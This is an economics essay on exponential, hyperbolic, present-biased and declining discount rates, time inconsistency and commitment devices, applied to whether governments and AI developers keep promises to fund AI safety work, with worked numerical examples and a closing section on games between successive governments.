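# Discounting, time inconsistency and institutional commitment to AI safety investment

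## Discounting and what counts as breaking a commitment

Discounting means giving costs and benefits less weight the further in the future they lie. Governments discount when deciding whether to build a railway, and companies do so when choosing between investments. Some ways of discounting lead to time inconsistency, in which a planner chooses the best plan but later prefers a different one despite learning nothing new. Economists developed both ideas with savers and consumers in mind, but the ideas also apply to the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and AI developers promise money, staff, computing power and restraint to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and the costs of keeping these promises come before most of the benefits. If institutions discount in a way that leads to time inconsistency, they will predictably break their promises when the costs come due. They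 also break promises for many other reasons, so a broken promise is poor evidence about discounting until we know what kind of break it was.

### Rates, factors and schedules

A discount rate is the yearly percentage a planner uses to convert future costs and benefits into today's values. A discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the planner gives to one unit of benefit at a given future date. At a rate of 3.5%, a benefit of 100 due in a year is worth 100/1.035, or 96.6, today, so the factor for that year is 0.966. A project's present value is the sum of its yearly net benefits, each multiplied by the factor for that year. British officials use the table of standard factors in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* to compare projects whose costs and benefits arise at different times.

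*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) distinguishes time discounting from time preference. Time discounting covers any reason for caring less about a future consequence, including doubt about whether it will happen. Time preference is narrower and means wanting well-being now rather than later, simply because it is now. A ministry might give little weight to a benefit in 2040 because it doubts the benefit will ever come, or merely because 2040 is far away. Evidence that the benefit will come can remove the first reason but not the second.

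The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the standard formula in 1937. It values a stream of future well-being as a weighted sum, with weights that shrink by the same proportion each year. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise anything of this form, and he disavowed any connection with welfare. Economists adopted the formula even though nobody had tested it, and Frederick and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest. Researchers later tested it, and its failures partly led to the rival models below.

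Samuelson's version is exponential discounting, with one constant rate r whatever the distance in time. The factor for a date t years away is

D(t) = 1/(1 + r)^t.

Hyperbolic discounting uses a rate that falls steadily with distance. Its simplest form is

D(t) = 1/(1 + at),

where a larger a means more impatience. The yearly rate implied at distance t is roughly a/(1 + at), so with a = 0.1 it starts at 10%, drops to 5% for events ten years off and is below 1% at a century. Psychologists arrived at curves of this family through experiments on animals and later on people.

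Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), wanted something easier to calculate with, and took over a formula that two earlier economists had devised for altruism between generations. This is beta-delta discounting, or present bias. Whatever happens now has a weight of 1, and everything later has the weight

D(t) = βδ^t.

Delta (δ) is a constant yearly discount factor. Beta (β), when below 1, is an extra discount that a planner applies once to everything that is not immediate, whether it is one year away or fifty.

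Declining discount rates, finally, are a schedule that an institution writes down: one rate for the near future, lower rates for later stretches. The factor is the product of the yearly ones,

D(t) = 1/[(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + rₜ)].

HM Treasury long used discount rates of 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. It lowered the headline rate to 3% in 2026 (University of York, 2026). The older schedule is a convenient comparison because it is identical to a constant 3.5% rate for the first 30 years.

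| Weight today on one unit of benefit due in | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 3.5% | 0.966 | 0.709 | 0.356 | 0.032 |
| Hyperbolic, a = 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.091 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.7, δ = 0.98 | 0.686 | 0.572 | 0.382 | 0.093 |
| Declining, 3.5% then 3.0% then 2.5% | 0.966 | 0.709 | 0.356 | 0.051 |

In the beta-delta row, the planner cuts the weight by nearly a third in the first year, but by only another 17% between year 1 and year 10. The first-year drop accounts for almost all of what follows.

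### Will the planner obey the plan?

The economist Robert Strotz was the first to state the problem properly. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), he imagined a person who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over several years, with no uncertainty about income or tastes. The person works out the best plan as of today, and Strotz asked whether they would "abide by it or disobey it" if they were free to reconsider later and every expectation had come true. He concluded that, in general, the person will disobey it.

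A planner choosing the best plan today weighs one future year against another by how fast the discount weights fall between them, measured from today. When the planner reconsiders in five years, both years are five years closer and sit on a different part of the discount curve. If the curve falls faster there, the planner gives the earlier year more relative weight than before. The two comparisons agree at every date only if the curve falls at the same proportional rate everywhere, which is exponential discounting. In Strotz's example, a constant rate gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance whether one asks in 1956 or in 1957, so the plan made in 1956 still holds.

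A plan is time-consistent if a planner who judged it best today still judges it best later, having learned nothing new. Strotz's proof requires the weights to depend on distance from the present. He contrasted this with a weight that depends on the calendar, such as the extra pleasure of champagne on one's birthday, which does not change as the birthday approaches. Time invariance means using the same ranking rule at every date, with time counted from that date. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, stress that this is a separate property from time consistency, so a schedule of declining rates does not always produce reversals. Beta-delta planners who restart the clock each year do produce them, because in Laibson's algebra the trade-off between next year and the year after involves δ alone when seen from this year, but βδ once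 next year has arrived.

The theory began with one person's spending, so applying it to a ministry or a company requires an argument. *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters* (Harstad 2015), a paper mainly about climate policy, offers four. Policy makers are people, and are impatient like other people. They also need votes from people who share that impatience. A government may also be morally right to weigh the future as its citizens do. And even if every individual discounts at a constant rate, a group will be inconsistent when its members' rates differ. The first two arguments depend on whether politicians are as impatient as the rest of us, which is an empirical question. The last seems to me the strongest because it doesn't require anyone to have a weak will, though it assumes the group uses a time-invariant rule. Strotz himself mentioned politics only in his last footnote,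 which refers to decisions to balance a budget "not this year, but next".

### A safety programme that never starts

AI safety investment is the use of money, staff, computing power or delay to lower the risk of serious harm from AI systems. It includes researchers' salaries, processor time for testing a model instead of training the next one, security for the model's files, and months in which a finished product earns nothing because the tests are still running. The institution bears all of this immediately. The benefit is mostly a lower hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. This benefit comes later because research takes years to turn into methods that engineers can use, and the systems that most need those methods may not exist yet. Much of the benefit also goes to people outside the institution, which gives it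 a reason to underinvest at every date, regardless of the delay.

Suppose a government agency is considering a safety programme that will cost 100 next year and yield 140 ten years after that. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 0.98. Seen a year ahead:

- cost: 100 × 0.7 × 0.98 = 68.6
- benefit: 140 × 0.7 × 0.98¹¹ = 78.5

The agency approves the programme. A year goes by and the payment falls due. The cost is now immediate, so the agency takes nothing off it, while the benefit is still ten years away:

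- cost: 100
- benefit: 140 × 0.7 × 0.98¹⁰ = 80.1

The agency postpones the programme because the weight on the cost has risen by 46% and the weight on the benefit by 2%. The programme is the same as before, and nobody has learned anything new. This is a preference reversal, a change of choice by the same decision-maker caused only by the passage of time.

A year ahead, β discounts both the cost and the benefit, so it cancels, and the agency will approve any programme that returns more than 122 for an outlay of 100. When the money is due, β discounts only the benefit, so the agency will pay only for a return above 175. It therefore approves programmes that return between 122 and 175 but later declines to fund them. An exponential planner with the same δ would use the threshold of 122 both times.

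The ten-year wait is nearly irrelevant. If the benefit came one year after the cost, the agency on the day would value it at 140 × 0.7 × 0.98, which is 96, and would still postpone. It postpones because the cost is immediate and the benefit is not, so believing that dangerous AI systems are close would not by itself stop it from postponing the programme. The hyperbolic curve with a = 0.1 behaves differently. The agency then requires a return of 200 on the day, 191 when asked a year ahead and 150 when asked ten years ahead. Promises made shortly before the cost is due are therefore fairly safe, while those made long in advance are at risk. Predicting broken promises requires knowing which curve an institution follows, as well as whether its discount rate declines.

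What the agency does next depends on whether it foresees its own later reversals, as a sophisticated planner does and a naive one does not. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) analyses both types for a task that a person must do exactly once. When the cost is immediate, naive people repeatedly put the task off, each time believing they will do it next time, and even a slight present bias can do them great harm. Sophisticated people know what delay will lead to and do the task sooner. The agency in the example is naive. In the year of postponement it considers starting next year, again finds 68.6 against 78.5, and renews its promise. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an extreme example with a computer agent that looks only two steps ahead. At every step it can collect a reward or move on to a slightly better one, and because it always plans to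 collect at the next step, it never collects anything.

Foresight helps the agency less than it helps O'Donoghue and Rabin's subjects, because their task has a final deadline, whereas a safety programme can lapse. On the start date, the agency values starting the programme at 80.1 − 100, a loss of 19.9, and knowing that it will decide the same way next year does not turn that loss into a gain. Foresight does give the agency a reason to act earlier. A year ahead, it values the programme at 78.5 − 68.6, or 9.9, and a sophisticated agency would pay up to that amount to make cancellation impossible.

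An arrangement of that sort is a commitment device, which penalises or prevents a later change of course. Strotz opened his paper with Odysseus asking his crew to bind him, and found everyday examples in insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs. Laibson added pension accounts with penalties for early withdrawal, and most other assets that are hard to sell quickly. A planner who cannot find a device is left with what Strotz called consistent planning, which means rejecting every plan one would not carry out and choosing the best of the rest. For the agency, that means proposing only programmes that clear 175. Harstad describes a subtler route, in which today's policy makers invest in research that makes the right choice cheaper for whoever decides later. In the case of clean energy, he finds that basic research deserves a larger subsidy than installing the equipment because it influences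 more of the later steps. Safety research might work the same way if it made safeguards cheaper.

Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often. His explanation was that, because the future is uncertain, people also make sacrifices to keep their options open, and he judged this to be "of overwhelming importance". This matters a great deal in AI, which changes so fast that a rigid promise could tie an institution to the wrong programme.

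### Five reasons to drop a promise

A preference reversal is one reason why an institution drops a commitment. The other four can look just like it from outside.

New information is the most respectable reason for breaking a commitment, and Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show how hard it is to rule out. They take a well-known experiment in which about half the participants picked a healthy snack a week in advance and only a fifth stuck with healthy food on the day. This looks like a loss of self-control, but new information could also explain it. Suppose each person expects a one in five chance of feeling so full that the healthy snack is better by 5 points, and otherwise expects the unhealthy one to be better by 1. The healthy snack is better by 0.2 on average, so it is sensible to choose it in advance and then switch on four days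 out of five. Safety promises often have this structure. A ministry may fund a programme as insurance against a threat that will probably prove minor, and then cut it when the threat does prove minor. It would break most of its promises this way, even though it had been consistent throughout.

A commitment may also be dropped because the decision-maker changes, as after an election or the appointment of a new chief executive or board. In that case, nobody's preferences need be inconsistent. Strotz blurred this distinction by describing a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and comparing the saver to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate until he dies, and the next takes over with favourites of his own. The comparison is illuminating for a single person, but for institutions it is better to separate a change of mind from a change of decision-maker, because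 the remedies raise different questions. Someone who fears their own reversal would welcome being bound, but a successor never agreed to it and may have won office by promising the opposite.

Pressure from rivals can lead an institution to abandon a commitment that it would gladly keep if they kept theirs. A developer that delays a release for safety tests loses customers to one that does not, and the loss may grow after the promise is made. The remedy is an agreement among the rivals, because binding one developer alone could leave it worse off without making the world safer.

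Lastly, some promises never bound anyone, because they name neither a sum nor a date, or because nobody has standing to complain if they are broken. The institution may have wanted only the credit for announcing them. Contract law offers limited help. Laibson points out that American courts will make a party who breaks a contract compensate the other side for its loss, but will generally refuse to enforce a penalty designed only to compel performance. If I promise you that I will save more and I don't, you have lost nothing and can collect nothing. A company's promise to spend more on its own safety research can face the same problem. The lapse of such a promise is not necessarily a reversal, since the company may never have planned to keep it.

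### How to recognise a preference reversal

A withdrawal is a preference reversal if the same people who made a promise back out when the cost falls due, with no news, while still endorsing the promise for later dates. If the people are the same, a change of leadership is not the cause, and if there is no news, including news of what competitors are doing, neither learning nor rivalry explains the withdrawal. Continued support for later dates is the most telling sign. Someone who has concluded that a safety programme is a waste of money will want it cancelled next year and the year after, whereas the agency in the worked example still wants it next year. The promise's terms must also have been definite enough for its maker to have planned to meet them.

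Even a case that seems to pass deserves some suspicion. Strack and Taubinsky prove that, under fairly general assumptions, an observer who sees only the choices can reject time consistency only if the later ranking is *always* the reverse of the earlier one, whatever people learn in between. They constructed a data set in which people plan to split some work evenly between two dates and later shift a little of it away from the nearer one. Depending on assumptions about when people learn how tiresome the work will be, the same data fit a beta of 0.15 (extreme present bias) or 8.17 (extreme future bias). A changed choice also does not imply that the person was present-biased to begin with. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) had economics students choose between a sooner payment and a slightly larger one a week later, first some weeks in advance and again when the sooner payment had become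 immediate. About half of those whose choices were inconsistent had shown no special impatience for immediate money at the start. One explanation Halevy considers is an unforeseen need for cash.

Using a commitment device is stronger evidence of time inconsistency in a person than in an institution. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that researchers treat such devices as "smoking guns", because a time-consistent person has no reason to restrict their own options. A time-consistent government may still use one to limit what the opposition can do in office, or to reassure lenders. The absence of a device doesn't show that an institution is time-consistent either, because a naive institution, which doesn't foresee its own inconsistency, won't look for one.

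Repeated postponement is better evidence of time inconsistency than a single delay. Officials might postpone a programme once, while still promising to fund it later, because a recession has made this year's money unusually scarce. A consistent planner would do the same. If budgets recover and the same officials keep postponing the programme, each time promising to start the following year, the recession no longer explains the delay. They may still have postponed because of something they learned in the meantime, and in AI they will usually have learned something.

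## When declining discount rates cause reversals and when they do not

Economists have urged governments to use declining discount rates. Three of their arguments start from uncertainty about interest rates, economic growth or survival, and a fourth starts from disagreement among people. None of the four relies on impatience, but all produce a curve much like the one psychologists found in impatient animals and students. Whether an institution that uses such a curve will reverse its plans depends on why the rate declines and on what the institution does at its next review.

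### Averaging over rates that nobody knows

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) considered an investment made today whose effects come generations later, when nobody can say what return capital will earn. Some unimagined technology might bring very rapid growth, or people might feel crowded, polluted and disappointed in technical progress, and these two futures imply very different interest rates. He advised calculating the discount factor under each possible rate and then averaging the factors, not the rates.

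Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Declining Discount Rates*, give a small example. The rate will be constant for ever, but it is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. With continuous compounding, the factor for a benefit t years away at rate r is e^(−rt), so the average factor at ten years is

½(e^(−0.1) + e^(−0.7)) = ½(0.905 + 0.497) = 0.701.

If a constant discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average discount factor at ten years is 0.70, the same as a known rate of 3.6% would give. At a hundred years the average is ½(0.368 + 0.001), or 0.184, which matches a known rate of 1.7%. At 400 years the equivalent rate is 1.17%. A planner who averaged the rates instead of the factors would use 4% throughout and give a benefit a century away a weight of 0.018 instead of 0.184.

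The equivalent rate falls because compounding shrinks the discount factor in the 7% scenario to almost nothing. At a hundred years, almost all of the average factor comes from the 1% scenario. Weitzman proved that the equivalent rate always falls towards the lowest possible rate, and that the yearly rate drops fastest where the plausible rates are most spread out. The equivalent rate falls only if the uncertainty persists. If the rate varied independently from year to year, high and low years would cancel out and the equivalent rate would stay flat. Newell and Pizer (2000), in *Discounting the Distant Future*, looked for persistence in two centuries of American interest rates. In their model, the yearly rate falls from 4% to 2% in one century if shocks to the rate never fade, and in three centuries if rates drift back towards an average.

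The equivalent rate rises over time instead of falling if we average growth factors (how much a sum invested today will have grown by a given year) rather than discount factors, as Weitzman did. In the example, it is 6.3% at a hundred years and keeps rising towards 7%. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, showed that the contradiction disappears once people adjust their consumption optimally, and that the rate does fall towards its lowest value. Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, still objected to Weitzman's averaging as a shortcut, and found no standard kind of social preference that supports it in general. The finding that the rate falls seems more reliable than the exact rates the shortcut produces.

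### Uncertain growth

The standard alternative is the Ramsey formula, which derives the discount rate from economic growth:

r = u + ηg.

Here u is the yearly rate at which a planner discounts people's well-being merely because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption per head grows by 1.3% a year, people in two centuries will consume more than thirteen times as much as people now, so an extra dollar will do them less good.

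Because future growth is uncertain, a prudent planner saves a little more, which lowers the discount rate by ½η²σ², where σ is the typical size of the yearly surprises in growth. *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2014) puts this correction at about a quarter of a percentage point for the United States. If the surprises are independent, the correction is the same at every distance and the rate stays constant. If a bad year makes another bad year more likely, the far future becomes disproportionately risky, so the correction grows with distance and the rate declines.

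Uncertainty about the long-run average growth rate has the same effect. If average growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, with η = 2 and u = 0, Cropper and colleagues report a discount rate that falls from 3.7% today to 2% after 300 years. Models based on US historical data show a slower decline, and in one of them the rate falls from 4.3% to 3.4% over a century. The panel found the case for a declining rate compelling, but the schedule depends heavily on the model.

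### What survival teaches

A future benefit may also fail to arrive. If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, the chance that the benefit is still available after t years is e^(−λt), which has the same form as an exponential discount factor. In 1998 Sozou considered an uncertain hazard rate. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes his argument that a decision-maker should average this chance over the possible hazard rates, weighting each by its probability. For one particular probability distribution, the average is exactly the hyperbolic factor 1/(1 + kt), where k is the mean hazard rate.

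With k = 0.1, this is the curve of the safety agency that wanted a return of 150 on an outlay of 100 when asked ten years in advance, but 200 on the day. Its reasons for discounting now matter. Ten years without a disaster are evidence that the hazard was low all along, so by Bayes' rule the agency should lower its estimate of the average hazard from 10% a year to 5%. On the day, it will then ask for 1 + 0.05 × 10 times its outlay, or 150 for every 100, the same return it accepted ten years earlier. If it ignores the ten quiet years and still uses 10%, it will ask for 200 and cancel the investment.

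Halevy found a few people who behave like the agency that updates. Of the 117 students in his main experiment, 15 showed an impatience that changed with how far off the payment was, yet stuck to their earlier choice when the day came. A student might doubt at first that the experimenter will pay, then be happy to wait another week once the experimenter has brought the money. Only 3 of the 117, and 5 of 59 in a second run, fitted the textbook pattern, in which a person is more impatient about immediate money and applies the same rule at every date. The experiment's week-long delays and sums of about $100 are far from the scale of a ministry's budget, but the two kinds of declining impatience can clearly be separated in practice.

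The hazard argument is limited for AI because a decade in which weak systems caused no catastrophe is little evidence about much more capable ones. A planner who takes that view should not lower the hazard estimate much after years without a catastrophe, but also loses this reason for a declining discount rate. In Sozou's model, the rate falls only because the same unknown hazard applies every year, which is also why survival is evidence about that hazard.

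### Learning the rate, or starting again

Suppose again that interest rates are 1% or 7%, and that a government agency is considering a programme that costs 100 in ten years' time and returns 175 twenty years after that. Today the cost is worth 100 × 0.701, or 70.1, and the benefit 175 × 0.432, or 75.5, so the agency approves the programme.

After ten years, the agency knows the rate. If it is 1%, the benefit is worth 143 and the programme goes ahead. If it is 7%, the benefit is worth 43 and the agency cancels. It cancels because it has learned the rate, and it could have announced in advance the exact conditions under which it would do so. Arrow and colleagues state explicitly that a reversal caused by new information is not time inconsistency.

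Suppose the agency reaches year ten and still uses the same even odds. The benefit is now twenty years off, its average discount factor is 0.533, and 175 is worth 93, which is less than the cost. The agency cancels the programme although it has learned nothing new, and it would cancel any programme that returns between 162 and 188. This is a preference reversal. It occurs because the agency reuses a method that Weitzman designed for a single choice made before anyone knows the correct rate.

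A government department can observe interest rates for ten years without changing its discount rates, because its staff use an official schedule until somebody replaces it. Arrow and colleagues point out that a fixed schedule of declining rates will apply a higher rate in 2050 to the year from 2050 to 2051 than it applied to that year in 2012. As a remedy, Newell and Pizer proposed re-estimating the schedule regularly. Arrow and colleagues remarked that this may happen only rarely in practice, and that the British schedule of 2003 was still in use when they wrote.

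Even reusing an old table of declining rates does not prove that a planner is time-inconsistent. If interest rates have no tendency to return to an average, a planner who finds the rate at 4% after thirty years has learned that it did not fall to 2%, as it could have. The right schedule from then on is the original one, restarted, and a programme that fails under it fails because of that new information. An outsider therefore needs to know whether the officials checked the current rate before reusing the table. The Ramsey planner's case is clearer. As long as u is constant, the declining rate reflects growth forecasts, which the planner updates as growth happens, so the decisions are time-consistent.

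### Groups whose members disagree

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, asked 2,160 economists which discount rate they would use. Their answers averaged 4%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. He treated their disagreement as he had treated uncertainty about the rate, and derived a schedule of 4% for the first five years, 3% to year 25, 2% to year 75, 1% to year 300 and 0% after that.

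Arrow and colleagues thought Weitzman's approach mixed two kinds of answer. Some economists were forecasting returns, while others were stating an ethical view of what the living owe to later generations. Combining independent forecasts reduces the error, so a spread of forecasts justifies a much slower decline in the discount rate than Weitzman's. More evidence will not narrow a spread of ethical views. There is no true rate for the group to discover, so it cannot justify a later change of plan as a response to new evidence.

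Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, studied groups of this sort. In their example, Constantine and Patience make joint decisions by adding up their well-being. Each is time-consistent, with a yearly discount factor of 0.5 for Constantine and 0.8 for Patience (the original uses days). Offered 10 units now or 15 in a year, they take the 10, because its combined value is 10 × 2 = 20 and that of the 15 is 15 × 1.3 = 19.5. If both offers are delayed by another year, the values become 10 × 1.3 = 13 and 15 × 0.89 = 13.35, and they choose the 15. The pair is present-biased although neither member is. In a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the combined discount factor for a delay of t is exactly the hyperbolic 1/(1 + t).

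A group might try to avoid this by settling on one compromise rate. Suppose a committee has two members, one who cares only about this year and one who cares equally about all years, and they agree on a discount factor of ½ per year. One plan spends 100, 100 and 100 over three years, and another spends 101, 94 and 106. Both members prefer the second plan, since 101 is more than 100 and 301 is more than 300. But at the compromise rate the first plan is worth 175 and the second 174.5, so the committee would choose the plan that neither member prefers. Jackson and Yariv proved that some such case exists for every constant rate that doesn't belong to a member. Therefore, a group that is time-consistent and respects unanimous preferences must use one member's discount rate and ignore everyone whose rate differs.

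Voting doesn't prevent reversals. With a third member whose own factor is ½ and a third plan of 102, 94 and 103, a majority prefers the second plan to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. A committee could therefore adopt a safety budget, amend it and restore the original without any member changing their mind.

Millner and Heal replied that the theorem depends on how time consistency is defined. They distinguish three properties. Time consistency, in the ordinary sense, means sticking to one's plans. Time invariance means using the same ranking rule at every date. Stationarity means that, on any single day, the ranking of two plans does not change if both are delayed by the same amount. Any two of these properties imply the third, as Halevy had shown for single payments. A person who discounts exponentially has all three. A group with mixed discount rates can't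 have stationarity, so it must give up one of the other two. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency amounts to stationarity and time invariance together, so such a group fails it automatically. But if the group gives up time invariance, it can still stick to its plans.

It does this by changing how much each member counts. Millner and Heal proved that a group which adds up its members' well-being is time-consistent only if member i's weight after τ years is

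wᵢ(τ) = wᵢ(0)δᵢ^τ / Σⱼ wⱼ(0)δⱼ^τ,

where δᵢ is that member's own yearly discount factor. Constantine and Patience start with equal weights. A year later his is 0.385 and hers is 0.615, and the choice between 10 now and 15 next year comes out at 10 against 10.27. They wait for the 15, as they had planned. After ten years she has 99% of the weight.

To use this rule, an institution would have to choose a founding date, record each member's discount rate and initial influence, and then reduce the influence of its impatient members every year by formula. In a committee split evenly between people who discount at 1% and at 7%, the patient half would hold 65% of the influence after ten years and 95% after fifty. No parliament does anything like this. An election gives each voter the same influence as before, which restores time invariance.

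The shifting weights are fairer than they may seem, because Millner and Heal show that they are equivalent to constant weights on each member's well-being over a whole lifetime, including the part already past. They imagine twins who inherit a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and spends her half in ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who reviews the division when they are 70 considers only that Ada now has less, and gives her some of Bertha's money. Most people would find that unjust. The time-consistent planner gives each sister half at the start and never needs to change the division. This suggests a simpler way for an institution to get the same result. A coalition could give its patient members their share of a budget outright, to spend on long-term safety research, and let the others spend theirs. This would work as long as nobody reopens the division.

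Millner and Heal don't think governments behave like the consistent planner. Their other example is a country that finds oil, where each generation decides afresh how much to pump by balancing the opinions of whoever is alive. Time invariance describes that process better. Jackson and Yariv's conclusion therefore still holds as a prediction about governments, though not as a theorem about all groups. The predicted behavior differs slightly from a preference reversal, because the people who drop the plan may not be those who made it. Economists often model such cases as a game between successive governments.

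### The British schedule

HM Treasury's long-standing schedule is a fixed table of the kind that worried Arrow and colleagues. Its discount rate drops from 3.5% to 3% after year 30 and keeps falling in later steps, at a pace that follows Newell and Pizer's model in which shocks to interest rates never fade. Officials count the years from the date of each appraisal.

Consider a project that costs 100 in year 30 and returns 260 in year 60. Today the cost is worth 100 × 0.356, or 35.6. The benefit is discounted at 3.5% for the first 30 years and at 3% for the next 30, so it is worth 38.2. The benefit-cost ratio is 1.07, and the project passes. In year 30, officials apply the table again. The benefit is now only 30 years away, so they discount it at 3.5% for the whole period. It is worth 92.6 against a cost of 100, a ratio of 0.93, and the project fails. If officials reviewed the project annually,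 it would pass every time up to year 14 and fail from year 15 onwards.

The discount rate in the Treasury's table first steps down at year 30, so the table alone cannot reverse a decision if every cost and benefit falls within 30 years of the first appraisal. The agency that approved a programme costing 100 next year and returning 140 ten years later, and then backed out, would have needed a return of 141 under this table, both when it approved the programme and when it backed out. It would therefore have narrowly rejected the programme at the start.

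When benefits arrive after year 30, the required return rises between the promise and the payment, but only slightly if the cost is near. For a cost due next year, the rise is 0.5% for a benefit in year 60 and about 1% for a benefit in year 80. An institution would need to make its promise decades ahead for the table to cause a large rise. By contrast, France's 2005 schedule used 4% for 30 years and 2% after that, and under it the same project in year 30 has a ratio of 1.44 today and 0.80 when the money is due. Weitzman's 2001 schedule steps down after only five years, so it can reverse a decision about a cost five years away and a benefit twenty years later, if the return is between 181 and 190.

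### Consistent planners also delay

A consistent planner may have good reason to postpone a programme that passes the test. Suppose an agency can spend 100 now for a return of 200 in twenty years, the interest rate is again equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and the agency will find out which within a year. If it starts now, the programme is worth 106.5 − 100, or 6.5. If it waits, it will go ahead only if the rate is 1%, when the programme is worth 63.7. The chance of that is one half, so waiting is worth half of 63.7, discounted for one year, or 31.6. This is nearly five times the value of starting now, so a consistent agency would postpone a programme that its own appraisal had approved.

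The same reasoning can justify waiting when the uncertainty is about the programme itself, such as whether a research method will work on the next generation of AI systems, or when the cost is falling quickly. Waiting gains 25.1 in the example, so if a year without the programme does more expected harm than that, the agency should start at once. A planner with a constant rate who expects no news and no fall in costs has no such reason to wait, because each year of delay shrinks the value of a worthwhile programme. It is reasonable to ask an institution that postpones a safety programme what it expects to learn, and by when. An institution that can answer may still be wrong about the harm of waiting, but it isn't necessarily inconsistent.

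### When discounting predicts a broken promise

The table gives the return an institution would require on an outlay of 100, first when it makes the promise and then when the money falls due. In every row, the institution restarts its count of time at the review date and has learned nothing since making the promise.

| Discounting rule | Cost in 1 year, benefit 10 years later | Cost in 30 years, benefit 30 years later |
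|---|---|---|
| Constant 3.5% | 141, then 141 | 281, then 281 |
| British schedule, 3.5% then 3.0% | 141, then 141 | 243, then 281 |
| French schedule of 2005, 4% then 2% | 148, then 148 | 181, then 324 |
| 1% or 7%, even odds at every review | 141, then 143 | 153, then 232 |
| Hyperbolic, a = 0.1 | 191, then 200 | 175, then 400 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.7, δ = 0.98 | 122, then 175 | 183, then 262 |

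Discounting alone would lead a funder to break a promise only when the programme's return falls between the return required when the promise is made and the return required when the money is due. A programme that returns ten times its cost clears both thresholds under every rule, so discounting would not cause the promise to be broken. Programmes near the margin are at risk, but under most of the rules there are few of them when the promise is short. For a cost due next year, only present bias opens a wide gap between the two thresholds.

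The prediction also requires an institution that applies the discount schedule from year zero each time it reconsiders a decision. An institution that updates its estimate of the hazard after quiet years, re-estimates its interest rates, or shifts weight towards its patient members can follow a declining curve without planned reversals. The institution must also be free to reverse the decision when payment is due, with the same people in charge and no relevant news. If a finance ministry appraises a ten-year AI safety programme with an official table of discount rates, promises the money, and withdraws it a year later, the table did not cause the withdrawal. The likelier causes are present bias among the people who made the decision, or something that happened during the year.

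## Models of governments that cannot bind their successors

A government that expects its successors to reconsider its plans can take their likely decisions into account. Most models of games between successive governments or generations concern national saving or climate change. Applied to AI safety, these models help to estimate how much a government loses by being unable to bind its successors, and to identify what it can do instead.

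### A game played one turn at a time

*On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) models a line of generations that each decide how much to consume and how much to leave. Each generation cares about all its descendants but gives extra weight to itself, which is where Laibson's beta-delta formula comes from. Parents apply the same discount β to their children's and grandchildren's consumption, but the children apply it to the grandchildren's consumption and not to their own. The parents therefore want the children to save more than the children will choose to.

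Economists usually solve games between successive governments by looking for a Markov perfect equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each government follows a rule based only on current conditions that affect future well-being, such as the amount of carbon in the atmosphere. Each rule is the best available given that all successors will follow theirs. A government can therefore influence its successors' policies only by changing the conditions they inherit.

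The safety programme in the earlier example costs 100 next year and returns 140 ten years later, with β at 0.7 and δ at 0.98. This time, a new government that discounts in the same way will be in office when the payment is due. The benefit will then be worth 80.1 to the new government, so it will run the programme only if the cost is 80.1 or less. Today's government can fund research that would cut the cost from 100 to 80, which would lead the new government to run the programme instead of cancelling it. To today's government, the programme would then be worth 23.6, the discounted benefit of 78.5 minus the discounted cost of 54.9, so it should pay up to 23.6 for the research.

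A naive government expects the programme to go ahead anyway, so it would count only next year's saving of 20 and pay at most 13.7 for the research. A sophisticated government would pay up to 9.9 more, which is exactly what it would pay to make cancellation impossible. The research therefore works as a commitment device, even though it does not prohibit cancellation.

In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each government's rules depend only on current conditions, so an earlier government's promise has no effect on its successor unless it changed something the successor inherits. The successor faces no embarrassment, lawsuit or retaliation for breaking the promise. These models can therefore show what would happen if governments discounted in a certain way and promises had no force of their own, but they cannot show that real governments are like this, because they don't use any record of kept or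 broken promises.

### Climate policy over centuries

The most developed models of this kind concern climate change, where the costs come now and the benefits last for centuries. *Time perspective and climate change policy* (Karp and Tsur, 2008) models a catastrophe that would permanently reduce income. Emissions raise its hazard rate, and no later policy can bring the rate back down. Each policymaker either lets it rise or pays to hold it where it is. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 15.3% if no policymaker acts and 0.5% if they all do. Policymakers discount well-being at 3% a year at first, at 1% after 30 years, and eventually at almost zero.

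Holding the hazard steady is worth more to a policymaker who expects successors to do the same, so both permanent action and permanent inaction can be self-fulfilling. For a catastrophe that costs 20% of income, with 1% growth and η at 2, both outcomes are possible when holding the hazard steady costs between 2.0% and 3.6% of income. Karp and Tsur also calculated that a first policymaker whose choice applied for ever would pay up to 3.4%. At any cost between 2.0% and 3.4%, a succession of policymakers can therefore end up doing nothing even though the first would have liked to bind them all to act. Between 3.4% and 3.6%, they can end up doing too much.

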